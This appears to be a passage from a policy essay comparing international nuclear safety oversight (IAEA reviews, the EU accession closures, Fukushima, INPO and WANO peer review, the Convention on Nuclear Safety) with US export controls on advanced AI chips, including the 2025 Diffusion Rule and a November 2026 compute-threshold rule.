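The IAEA expects the whole process to take 10 to 15 years. In each phase the country works on the same 19 issues, which include the legal framework, the regulator, training, funding, the electricity grid, emergency planning, security and waste. The grid is easy to overlook. A large reactor that suddenly disconnects can black out a small grid, and the plant needs outside power to run its cooling pumps.

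A government can invite the IAEA to carry out an Integrated Nuclear Infrastructure Review. The government first evaluates itself on all 19 issues. A team of IAEA staff and foreign experts then reads the evidence, interviews officials and recommends improvements. Separate missions review regulators, sites and operating plants. As in Rwanda, the team only advises, and the government can build without following the advice. The IAEA's statute makes its safety standards binding only on its own operations and the projects it assists. A supplier or lender could make a good review a condition of the contract, but neither has to.

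Governments don't always follow the order of the phases either. The United Arab Emirates signed its contract for four reactors in December 2009, but the IAEA team that reviewed its readiness to order a plant did not arrive until January 2011.

### Barakah and Rooppur

The UAE, which had promised not to enrich uranium, lacked nuclear experience, so it hired people and companies from abroad that had it. William Travers, formerly the NRC's most senior staff official, became the first head of the Emirati regulator in 2009. The Korean state power company KEPCO built the four reactors at Barakah to a Korean design and took an 18 percent share in Nawah, the company that runs them. Many of the managers, inspectors and control-room staff were also foreigners.

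The Emiratis planned to learn from an identical plant in South Korea that was due to start first. In 2012 and 2013, Korean investigators found that suppliers had forged safety certificates for reactor parts. Workers had to replace cables at the model plant, which entered commercial service only at the end of 2016. Emirati trainees therefore had less time to practise on a running reactor of their own type. At Barakah, inspectors also found gaps in the concrete of the containment buildings, which the builders had to repair.

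Barakah 1 was due to start in 2017, but its operator, Nawah, was not ready. The regulator reviewed an application of about 14,000 pages, asked about 2,000 further questions and carried out more than 185 inspections before granting the licence in February 2020. The reactor started that August, and the plant's fourth reactor entered commercial operation in September 2024. The four reactors can supply about a quarter of the UAE's electricity.

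The three-year delay is the best evidence that the Emirati test was real. Leaving a finished reactor idle is very expensive, but the regulator still made the owner wait. Few countries could copy this method, because it requires money and a government that tolerates delay. It also makes the plant depend on foreign staff who can leave, perhaps just when a war or a pay dispute makes them hardest to replace. Barakah's safety record is too short to draw many conclusions from.

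Bangladesh is much poorer and has relied on one supplier. Its nuclear regulator dates from 2013, and construction at Rooppur began in 2017. Rosatom trained the Bangladeshi operators in Russia, and its specialists work beside them during the start-up. Russian state agencies also advised the Bangladeshi regulator. This was a practical way to get expertise on a Russian reactor, but it meant that the seller's government was helping to train the body that had to approve the seller's work. In May 2025 the Bangladeshi operating company dismissed 18 engineers and other officials after protests against its management. The dismissals are a bad sign, because a safe plant needs staff who aren't afraid to complain, but they don't show that the plant is unsafe.

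Turkey has gone further at Akkuyu, where a company controlled by Rosatom will own and run the plant as well as build it. Rosatom has decades of experience, so the regulator is the weaker party. Turkey created its present nuclear regulator in July 2018. Three months earlier, an older agency that also promoted nuclear energy had licensed construction of the first unit.

### The closures the EU required

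Outsiders have sometimes forced plants to close. The European Union required Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria to close a total of eight Soviet-designed reactors as a condition of joining.

| Plant | Reactors | Closed | Country joined the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignalina, Lithuania | Two RBMKs, the Chernobyl type | End of 2004 and of 2009 | May 2004 |
| Bohunice V1, Slovakia | Two early VVER-440s | End of 2006 and of 2008 | May 2004 |
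| Kozloduy 1–4, Bulgaria | Four early VVER-440s | Two at the end of 2002, two at the end of 2006 | January 2007 |

The early VVER-440 is a pressurised-water reactor, like most western ones, but its original emergency cooling could handle only a small pipe break. Neither type had a full containment, the strong, sealed building meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident. Western governments had wanted these reactors closed since the G7 summit of 1992 and tied some of their grants for safety improvements to closure. The European Commission later judged that none of the eight could be brought up to western standards at reasonable cost. The three governments accepted closure dates around 1999 in return for serious accession talks.

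The EU helped pay for dismantling the reactors, replacing their electricity and saving energy. In 2016 the European Court of Auditors put EU support for the three countries at €3.8 billion up to 2020, of which Lithuania was to get about €1.8 billion. The auditors estimated that decommissioning would cost at least €5.7 billion, or about twice that including final disposal of the waste. The EU's money didn't fully make up for the loss of plants that could have produced cheap power for years.

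Lithuanians objected most, because Ignalina supplied about 70 percent of their electricity. In a referendum in October 2008, 89 percent of voters wanted to keep the second reactor running until a new plant was ready. Turnout was 48 percent, below the 50 percent the law required, and the government kept to the treaty. Lithuania went from exporting electricity to importing much of what it used.

Slovakia spent more than €200 million improving Bohunice V1 shortly before it agreed to close it. In January 2009, when a dispute between Russia and Ukraine cut off Slovakia's gas, the government announced that it would restart the reactor it had shut ten days earlier. The European Commission warned that this would break the accession treaty. Slovakia left the reactor off when the gas returned.

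Bulgaria had the best case for keeping its reactors open. In 1991 an IAEA team found Kozloduy's four oldest reactors in very poor condition. The operator then spent a decade on repairs, new equipment and training. In 2002 another IAEA team concluded that the operator had dealt with the earlier faults at units 3 and 4, and that their safety compared well with that of other plants of the same age. Experts from EU governments visited in 2003 and were also largely satisfied. The EU still kept the closure date. Bulgaria shut both units hours before joining, and lost much of the electricity it had been selling to its neighbours.

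Upgrading was therefore a real alternative to closure at Kozloduy 3 and 4, and probably at Bohunice. Armenia and Russia ran reactors of the same generation for many years longer without a severe accident, though this is weak evidence because such accidents are rare. Finland showed in the 1970s that a Soviet VVER-440 could have a western-style containment, but the containment was part of the plant from the start. The case for closure was stronger at Ignalina. Engineers, many of them paid by Sweden, improved the plant's fire protection and later added a second shutdown system, but nobody had a practical way to build a full containment around such a large reactor.

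The EU was also easier on its own members, because it had power over the reactors of countries that wanted to join but very little once they had joined. Britain's Magnox reactors had no containment building either, and the last of them ran until the end of 2015. British engineers could argue that a gas-cooled Magnox core heats up more slowly after a failure, which gives operators more time, but no outside body tested that argument with anything at stake for Britain.

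By the standards for a defensible restriction, the accession closures did well on compensation but badly on review. The EU named a specific defect, and the countries could see the evidence. But once Bulgaria had agreed to a closure date, even fixing the plant would not have changed the result. The EU was also judging reactor designs, so an operator's skill at Kozloduy made no difference.

### Chernobyl and Fukushima

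The EU distrusted these reactors largely because of Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. On the night of 26 April 1986, the staff of unit 4 were testing whether a slowing turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps. The reactor's power had fallen far too low, and they had pulled out nearly all the control rods to raise it. In an RBMK, the chain reaction speeds up as cooling water turns to steam. The rods also had graphite tips, which could increase the reaction at the bottom of the core for a few seconds as the rods went in. When the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, the power surged and the reactor exploded.

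INSAG, a group of experts that advises the IAEA on safety, first put most of the blame on the operators, relying on what Soviet officials told it in 1986. In a second report in 1992, it gave much more weight to the reactor's design and to a poor safety culture throughout the Soviet nuclear industry. Some of the supposed violations had not broken any rule. Engineers had seen the effect of the rod tips in 1983, during the start-up of Ignalina's first reactor. The designers had told other plants, but nobody fixed the rods or made sure that operators understood the danger. So even after the accident, experts took six years to decide how competent the operators had been.

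The accident at Fukushima happened in a rich democracy, so the Soviet system alone cannot explain severe reactor accidents. On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant. A tsunami about 14 metres high then flooded most of its backup generators and electrical equipment, and three reactor cores melted. The owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared for a wave of about 6 metres.

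In July 2012, a commission appointed by Japan's parliament and chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa called the Fukushima accident "profoundly manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the plant's operator. The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and had let the industry resist or delay stricter rules. In 2008, TEPCO's engineers had calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible. Managers treated the figure as hypothetical, asked an engineering society to study it further, and built no new defences.

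A separate cabinet investigation, led by the engineer Yotaro Hatamura, examined the staff's actions more closely. It concluded that TEPCO and the regulators had failed to prepare for a severe accident because they did not believe one would happen. At unit 1, for example, a backup cooling system stopped working when the power failed, but managers thought for hours that it was still running. The operators on duty all held the qualifications Japan required, but none had ever used the system in actual operation.

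Earlier reviews had identified some of these problems. In 2007 an IAEA team visited the Japanese regulator and recommended that Japan clarify the division of roles between its nuclear safety bodies. But the team also praised the legal framework and found the regulator effectively independent of the ministry's promotional side, adding only that the legislation should make this independence clearer. Japan didn't host another review of this kind until 2016. A more obvious warning had come in 2002, when TEPCO admitted that it had falsified inspection records for years. It had to shut all 17 of its reactors for checks but was later allowed to run them again.

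An outsider grading countries by wealth, education or experience in 2010 would have put Japan near the top, but that grade would have missed the differences between Japanese companies. Tohoku Electric and Tokyo Electric were subject to the same regulator and laws, and their plants faced the same ocean. Tohoku Electric's Onagawa plant was closer to the centre of the 2011 earthquake than Tokyo Electric's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and was hit by a wave of about 13 metres. It shut down safely, mainly because the company had built it nearly 15 metres above the sea after one of its engineers, Yanosuke Hirai, insisted on allowing for very large tsunamis.

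Japan's new regulator later tried to judge TEPCO's fitness directly. Before approving two reactors at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, it questioned TEPCO's president about whether the company put safety before profit. It concluded in 2017 that TEPCO was qualified. In 2020 an employee used a colleague's identity card to enter the control room, and inspectors then learned that intruder alarms had been broken for long periods. In 2021 the regulator barred TEPCO from operating the plant, and it did not lift the ban until the end of 2023. The 2017 judgement was at best incomplete, but the regulator could correct it because it kept inspecting the plant.

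### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

Charles Perrow, whose theory of normal accidents Sagan applied to nuclear weapons, would have doubted that any such test could work for long. He developed the theory after the meltdown at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, in March 1979. A relief valve there stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room had gone out, but this meant only that the valve had received the signal to close. Another instrument made it seem that the reactor had too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling. Together, these small failures produced a situation that the operators' training did not cover.

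In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow described such a system as complex, because its parts interact in hidden ways, and tightly coupled, because it lacks slack. Complexity requires operators on site who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires strict central control and drilled responses. Perrow thought no organisation could do both at once. Extra safety devices don't solve this, because they add more parts that can interact. He concluded that society should abandon nuclear power, whoever ran it.

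A Berkeley group led by Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied "high-reliability organisations" that did seem to manage both, including air traffic control, US Navy aircraft carriers and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. On a carrier, officers normally give the orders, but when planes are landing every minute, authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem, and even the most junior sailor can stop a landing. People train constantly and expect things to go wrong. In one well-known case, a sailor reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine might suck it in. His commander sent the planes in the air to land elsewhere, had the crew search the deck, and publicly praised the sailor the next day.

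Critics object that the Berkeley group picked organisations because they had succeeded, so its studies can't show that their habits caused the success. Air traffic controllers can also keep planes further apart when trouble starts, but a reactor operator has no such option. La Porte himself thought that these organisations were rare, expensive and dependent on close scrutiny by demanding outsiders. Perrow, for his part, gave no exact way to measure complexity or coupling, so it is hard to say what evidence would refute his theory.

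Neither Chernobyl nor Fukushima fits his theory very well, because some people knew of the danger in both cases. Engineers had seen what the rod tips did, and TEPCO had calculated the height of the wave. The failure was in responding to the warning, which the Berkeley group found carriers did well. A regulator can examine part of a company's ability to respond in advance by following a few unwelcome reports through the company to see who read them, what consequences the writers faced, and whether anyone spent money as a result. A new operator has few such reports, so its first licence has to rest mainly on training, money and design. After that, the best evidence comes from inspectors on the site, so a large cut in inspection is harder to justify than a simpler initial licensing review.

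## Safety rules and peer review for every reactor operator

Government inspectors examine American reactors, and since the early 1980s the companies that own the reactors have also examined each other's plants through a private body called the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every American company with a power reactor belongs to INPO, which tries to bring badly run members up to the level of the rest.

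### A shared interest in the worst operator

Before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, American utilities had little to do with one another's reactors. In Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the first in-depth study of INPO, officials remembered each company as an island or an independent barony. Only one company owned the damaged reactor, but after the accident the NRC stopped licensing new plants for about a year and ordered expensive changes at existing ones.

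INPO's founders later told the NRC that by April and May 1979, many executives had concluded that they needed a way to help each other focus on safety. That October a presidential commission recommended that the industry set and police its own standards. INPO opened in December. Its first president was Dennis Wilkinson, a retired admiral who had commanded the first nuclear submarine.

Rees, who conducted well over 100 interviews, calls the companies hostages of each other in his title because another serious accident at any one of them could turn the public against them all. Their reputation is therefore close to a weakest-link good. They also share liability under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law that requires all reactor owners to contribute if an accident costs more than the operator's own liability insurance covers. Each can now owe more than $150 million per reactor for a single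 accident at another company's plant.

### Visits, grades and insurance

After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, a presidential commission studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill's *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) describes how INPO sent about 20 people to each plant every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies for that one visit. They studied the plant's data for two weeks, then spent two weeks on site, where they also watched operators handle simulated emergencies. They avoided checklists because INPO wanted plants to do better than the law required.

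INPO gives each plant a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathers the chief executives in a private room and shows them the grades of every site. Around 2010, roughly 40 percent of sites had a 1, 40 to 50 percent had a 2, and 10 to 15 percent had a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and others might offer to lend experts. At a dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1, and one former manager compared receiving this recognition to winning an Academy Award.

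These meetings ensure that the person who controls the budget knows about the reactor's problems. Michael Morris, chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's two reactors but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units (Claims Journal, 2010).

Poor grades also make insurance more expensive. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the utilities, covers damage to the plants themselves and charges less for sites with good grades. INPO membership is voluntary in law, but leaving would be very hard. A company that left would have to show NEIL that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably lose its cover anyway. None had left when the oil spill commission reported.

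### Peach Bottom

INPO's record at the Peach Bottom plant is less flattering than the frequent descriptions of it as the institute's great success. The NRC shut the plant in March 1987 because control-room staff were sleeping on duty. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote a long letter to the board of Philadelphia Electric, which ran the plant. John Austin (1988), one of the company's executives, forwarded the letter to the NRC.

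According to Pate's letter, INPO gave its first serious warning in December 1984, when its team found declining performance and weak accountability. A year later INPO gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive, met him privately and wrote again, but found the managers defensive. In the autumn of 1986 INPO saw some improvement and improved the plant's grade to 4. Witnesses later told an internal investigation that essentially all the control-room operators had been asleep or inattentive at some time in the months before the shutdown. Some had also played video games or held rubber-band fights.

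Six General Electric engineers, hired by Philadelphia Electric late in 1986 to make the operators more professional, exposed the problem. They reported what they saw to the company's managers, and when that failed, they told the NRC. The oil spill commission gives INPO more credit. It says that INPO's inspectors had reported the sleeping and that INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown. Pate mentions neither in his chronology, though he had no reason to play down INPO's part.

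INPO did much better after the reactors had shut down. Philadelphia Electric's recovery plan mostly blamed the operators. INPO inspected again in September 1987, gave the plant another rating of 5, and told the board that the trouble came from senior management. Pate warned that moving the same managers to new posts would change little, and asked the company to show his letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Several top executives lost their jobs. The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

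For more than two years, peer pressure failed against executives who didn't accept the criticism, but it worked when the company was losing money every day and couldn't restart without the NRC's permission. Executives elsewhere saw that INPO could help end careers, which probably made its later warnings more effective.

### Conditions for peer pressure

Peach Bottom shows that INPO needed a regulator behind it. It also helped that the industry was small. In about 2010, 26 utilities ran all 104 American reactors, so their chief executives could meet in one room. (By March 2025 the country had 94 reactors at 54 sites, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2025).)

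The utilities also had little reason to keep safety methods secret from each other. In the 1980s most of them had a regional monopoly, and state regulators set their prices. A company could tell another how it had fixed a pump without losing customers. Many reactor owners later had to compete on price, but they still sold identical electricity and shared liability for accidents.

Other industries lack some of these conditions. The oil spill commission recommended a safety institute for offshore drilling, but noted that oil companies vary more in size than reactor operators, use different technology at changing sites, and worry about revealing trade secrets. It also insisted that the new body stay separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby. But in 2011 the lobby set up a Center for Offshore Safety within its own organisation.

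The chemical industry started Responsible Care after a gas leak killed thousands of people at Bhopal, India, in 1984. Its members, like the AI companies that have formed safety bodies, had a common reputation to protect. But King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), found that American members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. Some firms may have joined to hide a bad record, so the programme didn't necessarily make anyone worse. At that time it had no outside inspections and did not expel members for poor performance, so a company could benefit from the programme's reputation without improving its own practices.

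### Davis-Besse

A serious failure of nuclear peer review came to light in March 2002, when workers repairing a cracked nozzle at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a football-sized hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid in leaking cooling water had eaten through about six inches of steel over several years, leaving only a stainless-steel lining about a third of an inch thick to hold in the pressure. NRC analysts later estimated that the plant's condition had created about a 6 in 1,000 chance of core damage over the previous year, more than a hundred times the usual annual estimate for a well-run plant.

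There had been plenty of warning signs. Staff had seen acid deposits on the lid, and rust clogged an air monitor's filters so quickly that they had to replace them every day or two. The owner, FirstEnergy, had put off a modification to the structure over the lid that would have made inspection easier. FirstEnergy belonged to INPO, whose teams visited regularly, but neither they nor the NRC's resident inspectors made the company inspect the lid properly.

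In August 2001, after cracked nozzles turned up at another plant, the NRC asked owners of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect them by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its planned refuelling shutdown. NRC staff drafted an order to shut its reactor, but then let the plant keep running until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later found that the agency had allowed this largely to spare the company money.

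Something similar had already happened at Davis-Besse in June 1985, when the plant briefly lost all the pumps that feed water to its steam generators, which remove heat from the reactor. According to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), the NRC had recommended an extra pump in 1979 but gave the owner time to study alternatives. A special inspection in 1984 concentrated on management and missed the weakness in the equipment. The NRC then began to examine individual safety systems in depth, a sensible change because equipment can be faulty even when the paperwork is good.

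The 2002 failure at Davis-Besse is harder to explain by a lack of rules or knowledge, because the industry knew that boric acid corrodes steel. But the plant had been producing electricity reliably, and both INPO and the NRC could easily mistake reliability for safety. In response, INPO told all its members to look for long-standing, unexplained problems, and in 2004 it published principles for a strong safety culture. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) argues that the regulator needs such a culture as much as the plants do, and the deadline decision at Davis-Besse supports that view.

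### The cost of secrecy

INPO doesn't publish its grades or reports. It told the GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, that publicity would make utilities defensive and less candid, and encourage them to aim for the legal minimum instead of excellence. The argument is plausible, because Philadelphia Electric's managers were defensive even in private. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to keep INPO's reports on plant incidents confidential.

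In about 12 cases over two years, the NRC decided not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry. One case concerned a loss of outside power caused by poor maintenance and training. The NRC still published most of its warnings, about 90 a year, and plants had to report individual incidents publicly. But when the NRC withheld a notice, people living near a reactor couldn't learn that it considered the problem relevant to other plants. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices whether or not INPO had sent its own.

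Private review can also replace public inspection. In 1982 the NRC cut its special inspections of plant management from ten a year to between three and six, partly because INPO was making similar visits. GAO found no evidence that the NRC was still relying on INPO this way by 1991. The NRC's own published ratings are less informative than they might seem. For 2025 it put five reactors in its second category and none in the three below. Davis-Besse had also looked good on the NRC's published indicators until workers found the hole.

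Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, has the opposite worry. He describes INPO as a monopoly controlled by large utilities, obsessed with paperwork and indifferent to cost. INPO does have little reason to consider that safety spending might make a utility close a reactor and burn gas instead. But its members pay for both INPO and the improvements, so they have a strong reason to object if its demands become pointless.

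### Review across borders

Chernobyl showed that an accident in one country could damage the industry everywhere. In May 1989 reactor operators from East and West met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which now includes almost every operator of a commercial reactor. Like INPO, WANO sends teams of engineers from other companies to review plants and keeps their reports confidential. Its Atlanta centre managed INPO's exchange programme with organisations from 12 other countries or provinces, according to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*.

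WANO has less leverage over its members than INPO does. No single regulator can shut all its members' plants, no single insurer covers them all, and a state-owned operator may care little about the opinion of foreign executives. TEPCO, the owner of Fukushima Daiichi, was a member, but before the 2011 accident WANO's reviews concentrated on daily operation and largely left a plant's design to its owner and regulator. After the accident, WANO's members agreed that reviews would also cover design and preparation for severe accidents, that every plant would be reviewed about every four years, and that new plants would be reviewed before they start. In 2012 Japanese utilities set up a national body modelled on INPO.

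Governments review one another under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which they adopted in 1994. The convention requires each to have a separate regulator, make reasonable improvements to old plants, and shut a plant that it cannot make safe. Governments may consider their country's energy needs when setting the deadline for a shutdown, which gives them a lot of room to delay. The preamble, reprinted in Euratom's *Convention on nuclear safety* (1999), leaves responsibility for safety with the state that has jurisdiction over the plant.

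About every three years, each government writes a report on its safety measures, answers written questions from the others, and defends the report at a meeting in Vienna. Industry takes part too, and INPO wrote a section of the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, the American report for 2026. The discussions are confidential, and governments can keep their reports off the IAEA's public website.

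According to the Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026), 13 of the 98 members submitted no report for that April's meeting, and 33 asked no written questions. None of those 13 has a nuclear power plant. Members asked 5,481 questions and got answers to all but 79. But Bangladesh, which was about to start its first reactor, was one of three members that did not respond to their questions, and the convention provides no penalty for that. Iran, which runs the reactor at Bushehr, isn't a member.

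The process gives Lithuania a formal way to question Belarus about the Astravets plant, and gives Belarus a reason to prepare an answer. But it can do very little about a government that doesn't care. Ukraine reported that it had lost control of its Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which Russia has occupied since 2022. Russia is also a member, but under the convention other governments could only discuss the matter and record their disagreement.

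| | INPO | WANO | Convention on Nuclear Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under review | American reactor owners | Operators worldwide | Governments |
| Frequency | About every two years | About every four years | About every three years |
| Who sees the results | Chief executives, the insurer, NRC inspectors | Mainly the operator | Other members, and often the public |
| Risk for a poor performer | Higher premiums, lost insurance, NRC action | Pressure from other operators | Awkward questions |

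### The Vienna Declaration

After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed a stricter rule for the convention. Its December 2013 amendment would have required governments to make sure plants were designed and built to prevent accidents and, if one happened anyway, to avoid releases that contaminate land for a long time, according to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015). Owners of existing plants would have had to pursue the same objectives when they looked for improvements, which could have meant costly work on old reactors.

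In April 2014 the members voted by a two-thirds majority to send the proposal to a special conference, according to the Council of the European Union (2015). Diplomats said the United States and Russia resisted it, according to a report published by Swissinfo. The United States had the most reactors, and Russia exported the most.

Opponents also argued that the amendment would get stuck in national parliaments, according to The Japan Times (2015). This was a reasonable concern, because an amendment takes effect only after three quarters of the members ratify it, and then binds only those that have done so. For years, some plants would have been under the new rule and others under the old one. But the argument also suited governments that didn't want to pay for improvements. The European Union, a smaller group with courts to enforce its laws, had already gone further in July 2014 by making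 a similar objective binding on its members.

On 9 February 2015, the conference's president, Argentine ambassador Rafael Grossi, offered a declaration as "an alternative consensus outcome," according to the IAEA, which he now heads. All the governments present accepted it. The Vienna Declaration kept much of the Swiss wording, including that existing plants should make reasonably practicable improvements, but it is a political commitment, as *Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety* explains on a German government portal.

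Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss regulator ENSI, gave two accounts of the result. In Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*, he said that the goal of improving nuclear safety worldwide "wasn't achieved." In ENSI's announcement, *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, he called the result a success. In 2026 the convention's members endorsed the declaration again and concluded from their national reports that they were following it. Those reports are weak evidence because each government was describing itself.

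### What happened to safety

American reactors run better than they did in 1980, when they produced about 56 percent of the electricity they could have produced by running at full power all year. This share, called the capacity factor, rose to 66 percent in 1990 and 88 percent in 2000, and has mostly stayed around 90 percent since, according to the US Energy Information Administration. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s, according to industry figures. Each of these shutdowns means that something went wrong and creates another occasion when safety systems could fail, although the shutdown itself isn't an accident.

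Neither figure isolates the effect of peer review. Longer intervals between refuelling raise the capacity factor without making a plant safer. About a dozen reactors, several of them poor performers, closed permanently between 1987 and 1998, which raised the fleet's average. After Three Mile Island, the NRC also required better control rooms, more training and more staff, just as INPO was starting its visits.

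Competition gave owners another reason to improve. From the late 1990s, price-regulated utilities sold about half of American reactors to companies that had to compete in wholesale markets. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, cites a study by Davis and Wolfram that found large gains in these plants' output. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this fear by comparing how safety changed at the plants that were sold with how it changed over the same years at the others. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a new national rule. On several measures, safety improved after the sales. In a summary for the public, Hausman concluded more cautiously that safety got no worse and may have improved.

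The result is reassuring about profit-seeking owners, but it can't show whether INPO works, because both groups of plants belonged to INPO. The comparison also relies on counts of minor events, since no American plant had a severe accident in those years. These counts can mislead, because a plant may have more reported incidents only because its managers report them more faithfully. Bizet (2017) found that closer local monitoring of French plants made managers report more faithfully but did not affect the care they took.

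Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette looked at more serious accidents worldwide in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2017). They compiled a list of 174 nuclear accidents since 1946, with damage estimates, and measured how often accidents costing more than $20 million occurred per operating reactor. The rate fell from the 1970s onward, with a significant drop after Chernobyl, and settled at about 0.003 per reactor per year, or just over one such accident a year worldwide. They had to estimate many of the costs themselves because no official body publishes a complete record.

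The same study found that after Three Mile Island, moderate losses became less common but the largest became more extreme. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as all the other accidents in the collection combined. This may be because operators became better at stopping ordinary faults, which peer reviewers see often, but remained badly prepared for events that none of them had experienced. But the drop after Chernobyl also followed changes to Soviet reactors, new national rules and the closure of old plants, and the data cannot separate their effects from those of WANO's work.

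No group of US operators stayed outside INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members. The most useful evidence is in INPO's files. If INPO gave independent researchers its old plant grades, they could check whether plants with poor grades later had more trouble, and whether the plants that got the most help improved faster than the rest.

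## Restricting AI chips by country, and how far the comparison with uranium holds

Governments that want to keep frontier AI out of some countries mostly restrict chips. Training a model also takes data, electricity and skilled people, but data and ideas cross borders easily, people can move, and every country has some electricity. Advanced chips are physical objects that very few companies can make. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best ones. TSMC manufactures nearly all of them in Taiwan, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the machines it uses to print the finest circuits. Because American technology goes into almost every step, the United States claims authority even over chips that never enter its territory.

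Restrictions on chips are also easier to enforce because a frontier developer needs tens of thousands of them working together, in a building with the power supply of a small city. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips weighs about 130 kilograms. A few of these servers are easy to hide, but a few thousand, along with their cooling and power lines, are much harder.

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides who needs an export licence and who gets one. In 2023 it extended the requirement to other countries, including the United Arab Emirates, because officials feared that Chinese companies would get or use the chips through third countries. G42, an Emirati technology company, got its Nvidia chips after months of negotiation. Winter-Levy (2025) recounts in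 *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* that G42 first had to sell its stakes in Chinese firms, remove its Huawei equipment and take Microsoft as a partner. The negotiations made the conditions clear to G42, but the United States could not negotiate separately with every company in the world.

### Three tiers of countries

In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted the world's countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy almost as many chips as they liked. Countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia, could buy almost none. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* puts the number of countries in the middle tier at about 150.

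Each country in the middle tier could import roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, or twice that if its government reached an agreement with the United States. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips didn't count towards the cap. A company based in the middle tier could import many more chips if it became a "validated end user", which required verifiable physical and computer security and a promise not to use the chips for abuses such as mass surveillance. A company from the first tier could get a similar status covering most of the world. It then had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States, no more than a quarter outside the first tier, and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country.

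The rule also covered the weights of the most powerful closed models, though no model at the time was large enough to qualify. It did not cover open-weight models.

Oracle, which rents out computing power, called the rule "by far history's worst government technology idea." It had an obvious commercial interest, but its argument was serious. Countries that found the American conditions too burdensome might buy from Huawei instead, and the United States would then lose the sales without getting those countries to accept its conditions. The Biden administration answered that China couldn't make enough chips for itself, let alone for export. That was probably right in early 2025, but the argument gets weaker as China opens more chip factories.

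The middle tier also included India and many NATO members, which were unhappy to be ranked below Norway. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration withdrew the rule. Associated Press' *Trump administration rescinds rule limiting AI chip exports to foreign markets* (2025) reports that the administration was responding to complaints from the technology industry and other countries. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gave as one reason that the rule downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status." Jaswant Singh had earlier made much the same complaint, less successfully, about the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

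### The rule of November 2026

For the next eighteen months the United States had no replacement. Chinese companies couldn't legally buy the best chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in other countries, and did. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

An interim final rule, in force since 19 November 2026, is meant to stop this. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if it knows, or has good reason to know, that the centre provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The 22 embargoed countries include China, Russia, Iran and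 North Korea. The rule also covers these companies' foreign subsidiaries.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". BIS calculates a chip's score by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. It takes 758 H100s to exceed the threshold, or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. Running at a realistic 40 percent of their rated speed, 758 H100s would need a little over two years to do the computing that Epoch AI, a research group, estimates went into GPT-4, OpenAI's main model of 2023. The threshold is therefore far below what anyone needs to train a frontier model in a reasonable time, and it will apply to a lot of ordinary business.

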